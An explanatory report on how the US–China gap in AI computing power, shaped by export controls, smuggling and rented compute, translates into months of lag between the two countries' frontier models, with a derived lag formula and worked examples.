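# How China's smaller stock of AI computing power is converted into months of lag behind the US frontier

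## The question, the export controls and the basic terms

The United States has several times as much computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) as China. American export controls account for part of the difference. Since October 2022, they have limited which AI chips Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, and its competitors may sell to Chinese customers. To judge how much the difference matters, analysts often convert it into time, so that a tenfold advantage in computing power becomes a lead of some number of months or years.

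Estimates put American AI computing power at five to ten or more times China's, yet Chinese models usually rank months behind the best American ones, not the years that such a gap might suggest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) supports the lower figure. In its catalogue of about 500 AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of total performance in early 2025 and China 15%, although the catalogue covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, counts among the field's most heated debates how the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less computing power to train its own.

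### What compute is, and what developers spend it on

Compute is the computing power available to train, test and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out the multiplications and additions that a model requires. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the total FLOP in a training run depends on the speed of the chips, their number and how long they work. Colossus, the fastest AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues found in March 2025, belongs to the American company xAI and has 200,000 chips with a combined peak speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A hundred days at that speed would come to about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Real runs get less because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips.

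A developer divides its compute between training, experiments and serving users. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model does well on its training data. Experiments mostly come earlier, when researchers train many smaller models to find out which methods and data to use in the final run. Serving, which the industry calls inference, means running the released model to answer users.

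The term "training compute" covers only the final training run, while a national stock of chips covers all of these uses. Pilz and colleagues note that companies have built up their fleets partly to serve a fast-growing number of users, and chips in use for that are not available for training. A country with five times the chips therefore does not necessarily have five times the training compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the decisive question is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the largest American training runs, and that national totals are the wrong thing to compare. Those runs used about 100,000 GPUs at the time, which the paper judged to be within China's reach, though it expected the requirement to rise into the millions by 2030.

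More training compute tends to give a more capable model because it allows a larger model, more training data, or both. A model with more parameters can capture more of the patterns in its data, and training on more data takes more operations. Each tenfold increase in training compute brings a roughly similar gain, so analysts compare developers by the ratio of their compute rather than the absolute difference. Epoch AI draws this relation as a straight line but warns that this is a simplification because returns may diminish at some point. Factors other than compute also matter. In the same essay, Epoch AI observes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and suspects that better data made the difference.

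### Algorithmic progress and the two kinds of lag

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lowers the compute needed for a given capability. Examples include the switch in the late 2010s to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and better filtering of training text. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that took the same amount of training compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025, and finds that the newer one does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From such comparisons, Epoch calculates that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year.

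Effective compute combines two sources of improvement by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress. A developer that doubles its efficiency without changing its training compute therefore doubles its effective compute.

A lag behind the leader can mean two things. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the laggard's current capability. The forward-looking lag is how long the laggard will need to reach the leader's current capability.

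Suppose the US and China are two drivers, with the US in the lead. Fuel represents training compute, kilometres per litre represent the quality of the methods, and distance represents capability. This year both cars run 10 kilometres per litre. The leader has 80 litres and covers 800 kilometres, while the laggard has 20 litres and covers 200. A year ago cars ran 5 kilometres per litre and the leader had 40 litres, so it covered the same 200 kilometres the laggard covers now. The backward-looking lag is therefore one year. If mileage keeps doubling every year but the laggard's fuel stays at 20 litres, the laggard will need 40 kilometres per litre to cover 800 kilometres. That takes two doublings, so the forward-looking lag is two years. The fuel ratio is four in both calculations, but the first includes growth in the leader's fuel and the second holds the laggard's fuel constant. If the laggard's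 fuel also doubled every year, both lags would be one year.

### Which chips the controls allowed

The US Commerce Department announced the first broad export controls on October 7, 2022 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). They covered advanced chips and the equipment for making them, so they affected China's own chip production as well as its imports. A finished chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 for "total processing performance" and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For example, a chip that performs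 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is exactly the threshold.

Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the standard chips for training large models, met both conditions. Because the rule required both, Nvidia could avoid the controls by weakening one. It made two versions for China, the A800 and the H800, and cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The chips still did the arithmetic for AI essentially as fast as before. A slower link hurts large training runs, in which thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, but engineers can work around part of the loss, and DeepSeek later trained on H800s. China obtained about 790,000 A800s and H800s before the United States closed the gap, according to CSIS's paper.

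On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) removed link speed from the test, so the A800 and H800 were no longer exempt because of their slower links. It also added a second threshold for performance density, which is the processing score divided by the area of the chip. Without this threshold, a company could have sold smaller chips that each fell under the limit, and a buyer could have combined more of them. The rule also extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, wherever they bought chips.

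Nvidia responded in November 2023 with three weaker chips, of which the H20 was the most important. The H20 has far less arithmetic power than the H100 but keeps very fast memory. Its weaker arithmetic is a severe handicap for training but matters much less for serving users. A model writes an answer piece by piece and has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often limits how fast it can answer. The export thresholds at the time covered arithmetic power but not memory speed, so they did not block the H20.

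Sales continued until April 9, 2025, when the US government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the change. In August 2025 Washington granted licences in return for 15% of the proceeds, but the Chinese government had raised security concerns about the chip. Nvidia's annual report lists only about $60 million in revenue under those licences.

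A larger reversal followed on December 8, 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a close relative of the H100 with more and faster memory, to "approved customers" in China, with the government collecting 25%, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff recounts in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the agreement into effect on January 15, 2026. Officials would now judge applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what its maker had shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips before export.

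Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate how this changed the gap between the best single chips on each side. The B300, Nvidia's top chip of 2025, has 23.6 times the processing score of the H20 but only 3.54 times that of the H200, the same gap as under the original 2022 rule. Per dollar, the American advantage falls from 5.16 times to 2.57 times. These ratios compare the theoretical peak speeds of single chips and leave out Chinese-made chips. A buyer with enough money and electricity can also make up for weaker chips by using more of them, so the gap in national computing power cannot be inferred from the gap per chip.

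US permission to sell chips also did not ensure their delivery. The first H200s reached China only in August 2026, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, held back approval for large-scale imports. According to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by November, while around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

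All these rules governed where chips went and who bought them, so a Chinese company could still rent time on American chips in data centres abroad. A mid-November 2026 rule addresses this by requiring overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) explains.

### From a ratio to a length of time

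Every conversion of compute into time has three steps. First, the analyst measures the compute ratio R, which is the leader's compute divided by the laggard's, counting all the chips in a country, the chips of one company, or the FLOP in one training run. Second, the analyst chooses growth rates, most importantly the rate at which algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given capability, and often the rates at which each side's compute grows. Third, the analyst calculates the time from the ratio and these rates.

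If R = 5, and the laggard has the same methods as the leader at the same moment but its training compute stays constant, it will match the leader's present capability once the compute needed for that capability has fallen to a fifth of today's level. Epoch AI's best guess is that this requirement falls tenfold a year, and it considers it 80% likely that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The laggard would need a little over eight months at tenfold a year, two years and four months at twofold, and about five months at fiftyfold.

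## How large the compute gap is, and why the answer depends on what is counted

Published estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese compute range from about 5 to 49, mostly because analysts count different things. They may count all the AI chips installed in each country, the chips each country adds in a year, the chips controlled by each country's largest developer, or the compute used to train each country's best models. The best-known figures describe national stocks and yearly additions, but a developer's lag depends more directly on its own chips and training runs.

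Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a standard unit, usually the H100-equivalent. A chip that does arithmetic twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two H100-equivalents.

### The installed stock

The supercomputer catalogue by Pilz and colleagues gives a ratio of American to Chinese capacity of 5 for March 2025. The catalogue covers an estimated 10–20% of capacity worldwide, but its coverage of China could be better or worse. The true ratio would be 2.5 if the catalogue included 20% of American capacity and only 10% of Chinese capacity, and 10 if those shares were reversed.

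Pilz and colleagues believe that the country shares are broadly representative. They note that Chinese owners may have become more secretive about their systems, but found no effect on their dataset's coverage. However, they include a system only if it has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its time, so a country that spreads its chips over many small clusters would appear to have less computing power than it does.

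More recent estimates are slightly higher. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay from the Hoover Institution, puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by a research firm that follows Chinese policy, gives ratios of 6 to 7 up to 2027 unless Washington enforces its controls more strictly. Rhodium divides the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms, so a chip that a Chinese company rents in an American data centre would count in both totals.

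### The chips added each year

The ratio is much larger when only new chips are counted. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) while the White House was considering sales of a new Nvidia chip to China. The paper projects that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports to China and nobody smuggled chips.

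The calculation uses Nvidia's B300 chip as its unit of computing power. American companies would supply 6.89 million B300-equivalents, most of them made in Taiwan. Three quarters of these, or 5.17 million, would go to the United States, in line with recent trends, and the rest to its partners. China would produce 167,000, so the United States would receive about 31 times as many as China makes.

The Chinese number is the least reliable part of the estimate. IFP averaged two forecasts for Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and added 50% for other Chinese companies. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast 62,000, while Bloomberg forecast 160,000. The ratio would be about 56 using only the low forecast and about 22 using only the high one.

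Both forecasts rest mainly on models of factory capacity. Every Huawei AI chip known to have been taken apart contained a processor from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled before the controls tightened. IFP also estimates that China's 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, would supply only 55,000 B300-equivalents. Any production above that would need stockpiled or imported memory.

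Smuggling changes the ratio even more. IFP assumes that smugglers divert 4% of American output, or 276,000 B300-equivalents, which is more than China's entire production. This lowers the ratio to 11.7. If chipmakers cannot raise output to replace the diverted chips, American buyers also get fewer, and the ratio falls to 11.2. With smuggling included, the forecasts for Huawei matter much less, because the ratio stays between 10 and 14 whichever is right.

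The 4% is a rough figure. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that China smuggled 140,000 chips in 2024. IFP assumed they were all H100s, calculated their share of that year's American output and applied that share to 2026.

Washington began to allow H200 sales in January 2026, so events did not follow these scenarios exactly. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) calculates that unlimited H200 exports would shrink the ratio for new chips to between 6.7 and 1.2, depending on Chinese demand and on how American companies use their newest chips. Actual deliveries stayed far below the volumes assumed in that calculation.

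A ratio above 11 for new chips is compatible with a ratio of 6 or 7 for the stock, because China's stock includes chips from earlier years, among them the A800s and H800s it bought before the October 2023 rule. For example, if the United States has 20 million H100-equivalents and China has 4 million, the stock ratio is 5. If they then add 24 million and 2 million, a ratio of 12, the totals become 44 million and 6 million, and the stock ratio rises only to 7.3. The ratios also differ because Rhodium's figure for China includes rented compute and IFP's projection does not.

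### The largest developers and the largest training runs

For single developers, the American side is easier to estimate. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, finds in *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* that 280,000 H200s would put DeepSeek level in computing power with xAI's newer site, Colossus 2, as it stood in March 2026. The H200 and the H100 have the same processor, so this is also about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The comparison implies that DeepSeek had far less, but does not show how much less.

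Epoch AI compared training compute directly, using a snapshot of its model database from January 7, 2025. It counted a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers was headquartered in China. In each group, it kept the models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they were released. It then narrowed these to language models and multimodal models, which also handle material such as images. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others.

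Since late 2021, training compute for the top Chinese models had grown 2.9 times a year, against 4.8 times a year for the other group. At 2.9 times a year, Chinese models would need about two years to reach the level of the other group's trend line in January 2025. Two years of growth at that rate multiply compute by 8.4, so the other group's trend line was about 8 times as high as the Chinese one in January 2025.

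The growth rates depend on how Epoch AI fits the lines. An alternative fit gives growth of 3.5 times a year for China and 4.3 for the others, with a catch-up time of 1.5 years, which implies a ratio of about 6.5. The difference between the fits grows as the lines are extended. The preferred fit gives a ratio of about 23 in January 2027, while the alternative gives about 10. Epoch AI later observed that models had improved without much growth in training compute, which is a reason to distrust both projections.

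Epoch AI also had no compute figures for 11 important models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it inferred them from benchmark scores. Using the compute ratio to explain differences in benchmark scores is therefore partly circular, although adding the 11 models did not noticeably change the trends.

A newer study, published by IFP in October 2026, puts the US advantage in training compute at about 16 times, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article in the Russian trade press. This falls between the two extensions of Epoch AI's lines, but it refers to each country's training capacity, which can differ from the size of developers' actual training runs.

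| What the ratio counts | US-to-China ratio | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed national stock | 6–7 | Up to 2027, estimated December 2026 | Rhodium Group: US installed base divided by compute available to Chinese firms |
| Chips added in a year | 31 without smuggling, 11–12 with it | 2026, projected October 2025 | IFP: forecast chip output, divided by destination |
| Largest single developer | US side only: about 280,000 H200s at one xAI site | March 2026 | IAPS: number of chips that would match Colossus 2 |
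| Training compute of the best models | About 8, for all other countries against China | January 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI's trend lines |

### Chip quality and software

Converting chip counts into H100-equivalents adjusts for each chip's theoretical speed, which can differ from its speed in use. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a theoretical speed of 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 76% of the H100's 989 trillion. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite tests by DeepSeek in which the chip reached only about 60% of the H100's performance. Based on those tests, a count that uses theoretical speed would overstate the 910C's computing power by about a quarter.

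Large training runs add further losses. Nvidia's link between chips is more than ten times as fast as the standard connection used with the 910C. Huawei has developed a faster link for its large systems, but it is still less than half as fast as Nvidia's. Huawei is also held back by its programming system, CANN, which is 12 years younger than Nvidia's CUDA and which developers describe as unstable, poorly documented and prone to crashes.

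Many Chinese teams use Huawei chips to serve users and save their Nvidia chips for training. Blablová and Rahman found that more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. A million H100-equivalents of Huawei chips thus adds less to China's training compute than a million H100s would. The difference may be shrinking, as ServerNews reports that by October 2026 Huawei had put more than 1,000 of its large linked systems into service and had brought forward the release of a chip designed for training to early 2027.

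Low yields also limit how many chips China can make. Yield is the share of chips from a production line that are usable, and estimates for Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, differ widely. IFP uses 12.5% for Huawei's AI chips and a conservative 60% for Nvidia's. Adjusting for these yields raises its estimate of the capacity of the United States and its partners to make advanced processors from 35–38 times China's to 170–180 times. Blablová and Rahman give yields of under 50% for SMIC and 90% for TSMC on the same type of production line. If SMIC's yield were close to 50% and TSMC's were 90%, the advantage would be only about 65 times. These factories also make processors for phones and computers, so none of these numbers is a ratio of AI compute.

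Estimates of Huawei's finished output agree more closely. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) tested very generous assumptions, with Huawei making 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The computing power of Huawei's yearly output would still drop relative to Nvidia's, from about 5% in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, which ServerNews cites, is below 4%.

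An analyst's choice of number format can affect the measured gap as much as the chips do. A chip can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, and shorter numbers allow faster but less precise arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B300, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, but Huawei's chips and Nvidia's older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, cannot. In its second analysis, IFP compared the computing power it expected each side to add in 2026, again assuming no exports or smuggling. It estimated an American advantage of 21 times with 8-bit numbers and 49 times with 4-bit numbers.

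For training, the ratio of 21 was the better measure of the gap when IFP wrote in December 2025, because IFP knew of no leading company that benefited from Blackwell's 4-bit speed when training large models. If developers adopt 4-bit training, the effective gap will widen even if the number of chips stays the same.

### Smuggled and rented compute

Official sales figures miss much of the compute Chinese developers use. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and investigative reports alone point to nearly 300,000, so the low end has solid support.

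Epoch AI estimates that China's legal purchases and domestic production came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Including smuggled chips, China's total at the end of 2025 was between 1.5 million and 2.8 million. Uncertainty about smuggling alone can therefore change the ratio between US and Chinese computing power by a factor of almost two.

Newer evidence points to about a million smuggled H100-equivalents by late 2026. In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The first Colossus needed 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million chips of that type. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the total in H100-equivalents could be higher.

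In an October 2026 study, IFP counts four sources of Chinese compute: domestic chips, legal imports, smuggling and rented access to data centres abroad. It expects them to total 4.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reports in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* that IFP attributes about 22% of this to smuggled chips and about 24% to rented ones. Those shares equal about 1 million and 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which leaves about 2.5 million for domestic chips and legal imports together.

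IFP projected that the total would rise to 8.8 million by the end of 2027 if earlier trends continued. Rented compute would grow from about 1 million to 2.8 million and account for more than 40% of the increase. The projection excludes the effect of the November 2026 rule, which also requires overseas data centres to get a licence before renting a Chinese company more than about 750 H100s' worth of compute.

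Rented compute is the least certain of the four. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold worldwide since 2022, of which large American cloud companies held about 16 million. It concludes that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million. If cloud companies know how much they rent to Chinese customers, they do not publish it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* found so much variation in its estimate of the Chinese total that it called for identity checks on cloud customers, partly so that the US government could learn the true figure.

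Renting changes both sides of the ratio. Suppose American companies own 16 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies own 2 million, a ratio of 8 by ownership. If Chinese companies rent 1 million of the American chips, Americans can use 15 million and the Chinese 3 million, and the ratio falls to 5. If they rent 2 million, it falls to 3.5. The compute that developers can use is the better measure for explaining how good today's Chinese models are, while ownership is the right measure of what China could keep using if Washington cut off access.

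### Two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group projects how the ratio would change under two American policies. In the transactional scenario, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027, then falls to 5 by 2030 if China fails to expand its own chip production, or to 3 if it succeeds.

In the enforcement scenario, the US government restricts remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. The ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it reaches 17 if Chinese production grows slowly and falls to 5 if it grows fast.

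If enforcement works, the ratio of US to Chinese compute would about double. IFP estimates that smuggled and rented chips make up 46% of Chinese compute in 2026, and without them the ratio would rise by a factor of 1.9. Enforcement cannot remove chips that are already in China, so most of this increase would have to come from ending rentals and preventing new purchases.

American policy matters most in these projections if China's own production stays weak. Enforcement then makes the 2030 ratio 17 instead of 5. If Chinese production grows fast, enforcement makes it 5 instead of 3. Rhodium considers a muddled path between the two policies more likely than either.

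### Concentration in one project

The national ratio of US to Chinese compute is a poor guide to the gap between the leading projects unless both countries concentrate their chips to the same degree. The ratio between the leading projects equals the national ratio multiplied by the American leader's share of US compute and divided by the Chinese leader's share of Chinese compute.

The compute gap between the largest American and Chinese developers can change even if China's number of chips does not. Suppose the US has 7 times as much compute as China, and the largest American developer controls 20% of US compute. If the largest Chinese developer controls 10% of Chinese compute, the ratio between the two developers is 7 × 20 ÷ 10 = 14. If it controls 20%, the ratio is 7. If the Chinese government gathered 70% of the country's compute in one project, the American developer would have only twice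 as much compute as that project.

China could match Colossus 2 by concentrating a fraction of its total computing power. The site had 280,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, about 15% of China's total at the end of 2025, using Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips. That is only 6% of the total IFP expects China to have at the end of 2026, although the largest American sites will also have grown by then.

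Chinese compute is hard to combine in practice. Blablová and Rahman calculate that the 400,000 Ascend chips Huawei aimed to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations in a year, about six times as many as the first Colossus could in a hundred days at peak speed. But dozens of developers share these chips and use many of them to serve customers, and large clusters of Huawei chips have run well below their theoretical speed. The training runs Huawei has disclosed used several thousand chips, while the largest American runs used hundreds of thousands. Smuggled and rented chips are no easier to combine, because they are spread across many owners, and the rented ones are also spread across several countries.

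RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole ecosystem more easily than an individual training run. A country short of chips can still give one developer enough to train a competitive model, but that leaves other developers with fewer chips for training and experiments, and companies with fewer for serving users.

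## The formula that turns a compute ratio into months

A compute ratio can be converted into a length of time because the leader once had as little effective compute as the laggard has today. If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year and the laggard has a tenth as much, the laggard has what the leader had a little less than a year ago. The derivation below is this report's own, and it starts with the simplest case and adds one complication at a time.

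*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how such lags arise but does not calculate them. As chips and methods improve, a given capability costs less to reach, so smaller developers can reach it too. The same improvements let the largest developers reach more advanced capabilities, so they stay ahead while their earlier ones spread. The lag depends on how fast these changes happen.

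### The derivation

Let R be today's compute ratio. The leader's compute grows by a factor of F each year and the laggard's by a factor of L. Algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by A each year. Suppose for now that both sides use the same methods at the same time.

The leader's effective compute then grows by F × A each year, so b years ago it was smaller than today by a factor of (F × A)ᵇ. The laggard's effective compute is smaller than the leader's by a factor of R. The backward-looking lag is the number of years b that makes the two factors equal:

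(F × A)ᵇ = R, so b = ln R / ln(F × A)

ln is the natural logarithm, and the quotient is the number of times you multiply 1 by F × A to get R. In the earlier example of the two drivers, R was 4 and both fuel and mileage doubled each year, so the formula gives ln 4 / ln(2 × 2), which is one year.

For the forward-looking lag, the target is the leader's present capability. The laggard's effective compute has to grow by a factor of R, and it grows by L × A each year:

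f = ln R / ln(L × A)

The formula does not include the leader's future growth because the target is fixed. The second driver's fuel stayed constant, so L was 1, and the formula gives ln 4 / ln 2, or two years.

Now suppose that new methods reach the laggard d years late. Its methods are then less efficient than the leader's by a factor of Aᵈ, and the gap in effective compute is R × Aᵈ instead of R. The backward-looking lag becomes:

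b = (ln R + d × ln A) / ln(F × A)

The forward-looking lag gains the same term, d × ln A, above the line.

### A worked example

Take R = 10, F = 4, L = 3 and A = 3. These values are illustrative, but they are close to published growth rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, and training compute for the top Chinese models had been growing about threefold. The product F × A is 12, not far from the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute that the AI safety group Redwood Research treats as normal in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*

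| Case | Formula | Lag if R = 10 | Lag if R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking back, compute growth alone | ln R / ln F | 20 months | 14 months |
| Looking back, shared methods | ln R / ln(F × A) | 11 months | 8 months |
| Looking back, six-month delay | (ln R + d ln A) / ln(F × A) | 14 months | 10 months |
| Looking forward, shared methods | ln R / ln(L × A) | 13 months | 9 months |
| Looking forward, six-month delay | (ln R + d ln A) / ln(L × A) | 16 months | 12 months |

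Algorithmic progress shortens the lag from 20 months to 11 even though both sides benefit from it equally. The laggard still has a tenth of the leader's effective compute, but the leader was at the laggard's present level more recently because its effective compute grew through better algorithms as well as more computing power.

The six-month delay adds less than three months to the backward-looking lag. Methods improve by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, in half a year, so the delay has the same effect as raising the compute ratio from 10 to 17. The leader's effective compute grows by that factor in under three months.

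A delay of zero is unrealistic even if there are no secrets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a developer that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. A three-month delay gives a lag of about 12 months.

### Which inputs matter most

The lag grows with the logarithm of R, so each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount of time, which is 3.3 months when F × A = 12. Ratios of 5, 10, 20 and 40 give lags of about 8, 11, 14 and 18 months. The published compute ratios run from about 5 to 49, a roughly tenfold range, but the lags they give differ by less than a year, from about 8 to 19 months.

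Under shared methods, faster growth in effective compute shortens every lag by the same proportion, whatever the ratio. If effective compute grew 144-fold a year instead of 12-fold, the logarithm would double and every lag would halve. Estimates of A differ enough for this to matter. The table below keeps R at 10 and F at 4.

| Yearly algorithmic progress (A) | Lag with shared methods | Lag with a six-month delay |
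|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.3 months | 15.3 months |
| 3 | 11.1 months | 13.8 months |
| 10 | 7.5 months | 11.2 months |
| 20 | 6.3 months | 10.4 months |
| 60 | 5.0 months | 9.5 months |

The value of 10 is Epoch AI's best guess. The value of 60 is the highest overall estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute analysis that gives a forecast of about 20 for the coming year.

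Fast algorithmic progress shortens the lag much less when the laggard receives new methods after a delay, because the lag is then a weighted average of the compute-only lag (20 months here) and the delay (6 months). The weights are ln F and ln A, which come to 56% and 44% in the worked example. As A rises, the lag moves towards six months, but it cannot fall below that unless the compute-only lag is also under six months.

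The formula also gives the same lag for different combinations of compute ratio and A, so one cannot infer either from an observed lag alone. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. With F = 4 and shared methods, a compute ratio of 5 produces that lag if A is about 4, and a ratio of 10 produces it if A is about 13.

R and F also have to be based on the same measure of compute. An analyst who takes R from national chip stocks should use the growth of the leader's national stock, and one who takes R from training runs should use the growth of training compute. The choice makes a modest difference. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about threefold a year, and the training compute of frontier language models about fivefold. A tenfold ratio converts to 13 months using the first rate and 10 months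 using the second.

### A widening ratio

The formulas still work when the ratio changes. With F = 4 and L = 3, the ratio widens by a third each year, from 10 today to about 24 in three years. The backward-looking lag then lengthens by 1.4 months a year and reaches 15 months after three years. The forward-looking lag already includes this widening, because today's value of 13 months is the backward-looking lag that an observer will measure 13 months from now, when the laggard reaches the leader's present level.

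How fast the ratio is widening depends on the data used. If A = 3, the lag would lengthen by 2.3 months a year at the growth rates Epoch AI found for each side's top ten models, which were 4.8 times a year for the US and 2.9 for China. At the rates for the single largest models, 4.2 and 3.1, it would lengthen by 1.4 months a year. If both sides grow fourfold a year, the lag stays at 11 months in both directions. CFR describes the American hardware advantage as rapidly expanding, while Epoch AI guessed in April 2026, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap had not changed much over time.

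A sudden change in the ratio affects the lag differently depending on which side moves. Suppose both sides have been growing fourfold a year and the laggard loses half its compute overnight. Its next models will match an older generation of the leader's, and the backward-looking lag rises from 11 months to 14. If the leader doubles its compute instead, the ratio changes by just as much, but the laggard keeps passing the leader's old milestones 11 months late. The lag starts rising towards 14 months only after 11 months, when the laggard reaches the level at which the leader made its jump. A backward-looking lag is therefore slow to reflect a surge in American data-centre construction, even without counting the time needed to train models on the new chips.

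The forward-looking lag rises at once in both cases, which is one reason to look at the two lags together. For mid-2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimates a backward-looking lag of about four to six months and a forward-looking lag of about nine to eleven months. If growth is steady, a forward-looking lag twice as long as the backward-looking one would mean that the laggard's effective compute grows about 3.5-fold a year while the leader's grows 12-fold. But a single unusually strong American model could produce the same pattern without that difference in growth.

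### Unsteady growth

The backward-looking formula is accurate if the leader grew at a steady rate over the length of the lag, and the forward-looking formula is accurate if the laggard grows at a steady rate over the lag ahead. Recent progress has been uneven. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Since then, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale fitted to many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A 7-point gap equals 6 months of progress at the faster rate and 14 months at the slower one.

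Compute growth could slow as well. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI estimates that the two used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and grow fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold, they will hold about 80% within five years and can then hardly outgrow the industry. Longer training runs have also contributed to past growth, but Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

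If F falls from 4 to 3, a tenfold ratio corresponds to a lag of 13 months instead of 11. Slower growth lengthens the lag because the leader takes longer to grow tenfold.

The effect is larger if algorithmic progress depends on compute, for example because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. On that view, if compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, A would fall from 3 to about 1.7, and the lag at a tenfold ratio would double to 22 months.

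In the extreme case, the leader stops altogether. Its present capability is a fixed target, so the forward-looking formula still gives 13 months as long as methods keep improving threefold a year. But if the laggard had been getting all its new methods from the leader, A would drop to 1 once the laggard had absorbed the last of them. If that happened immediately, the laggard would have only its own compute growth and would need 25 months.

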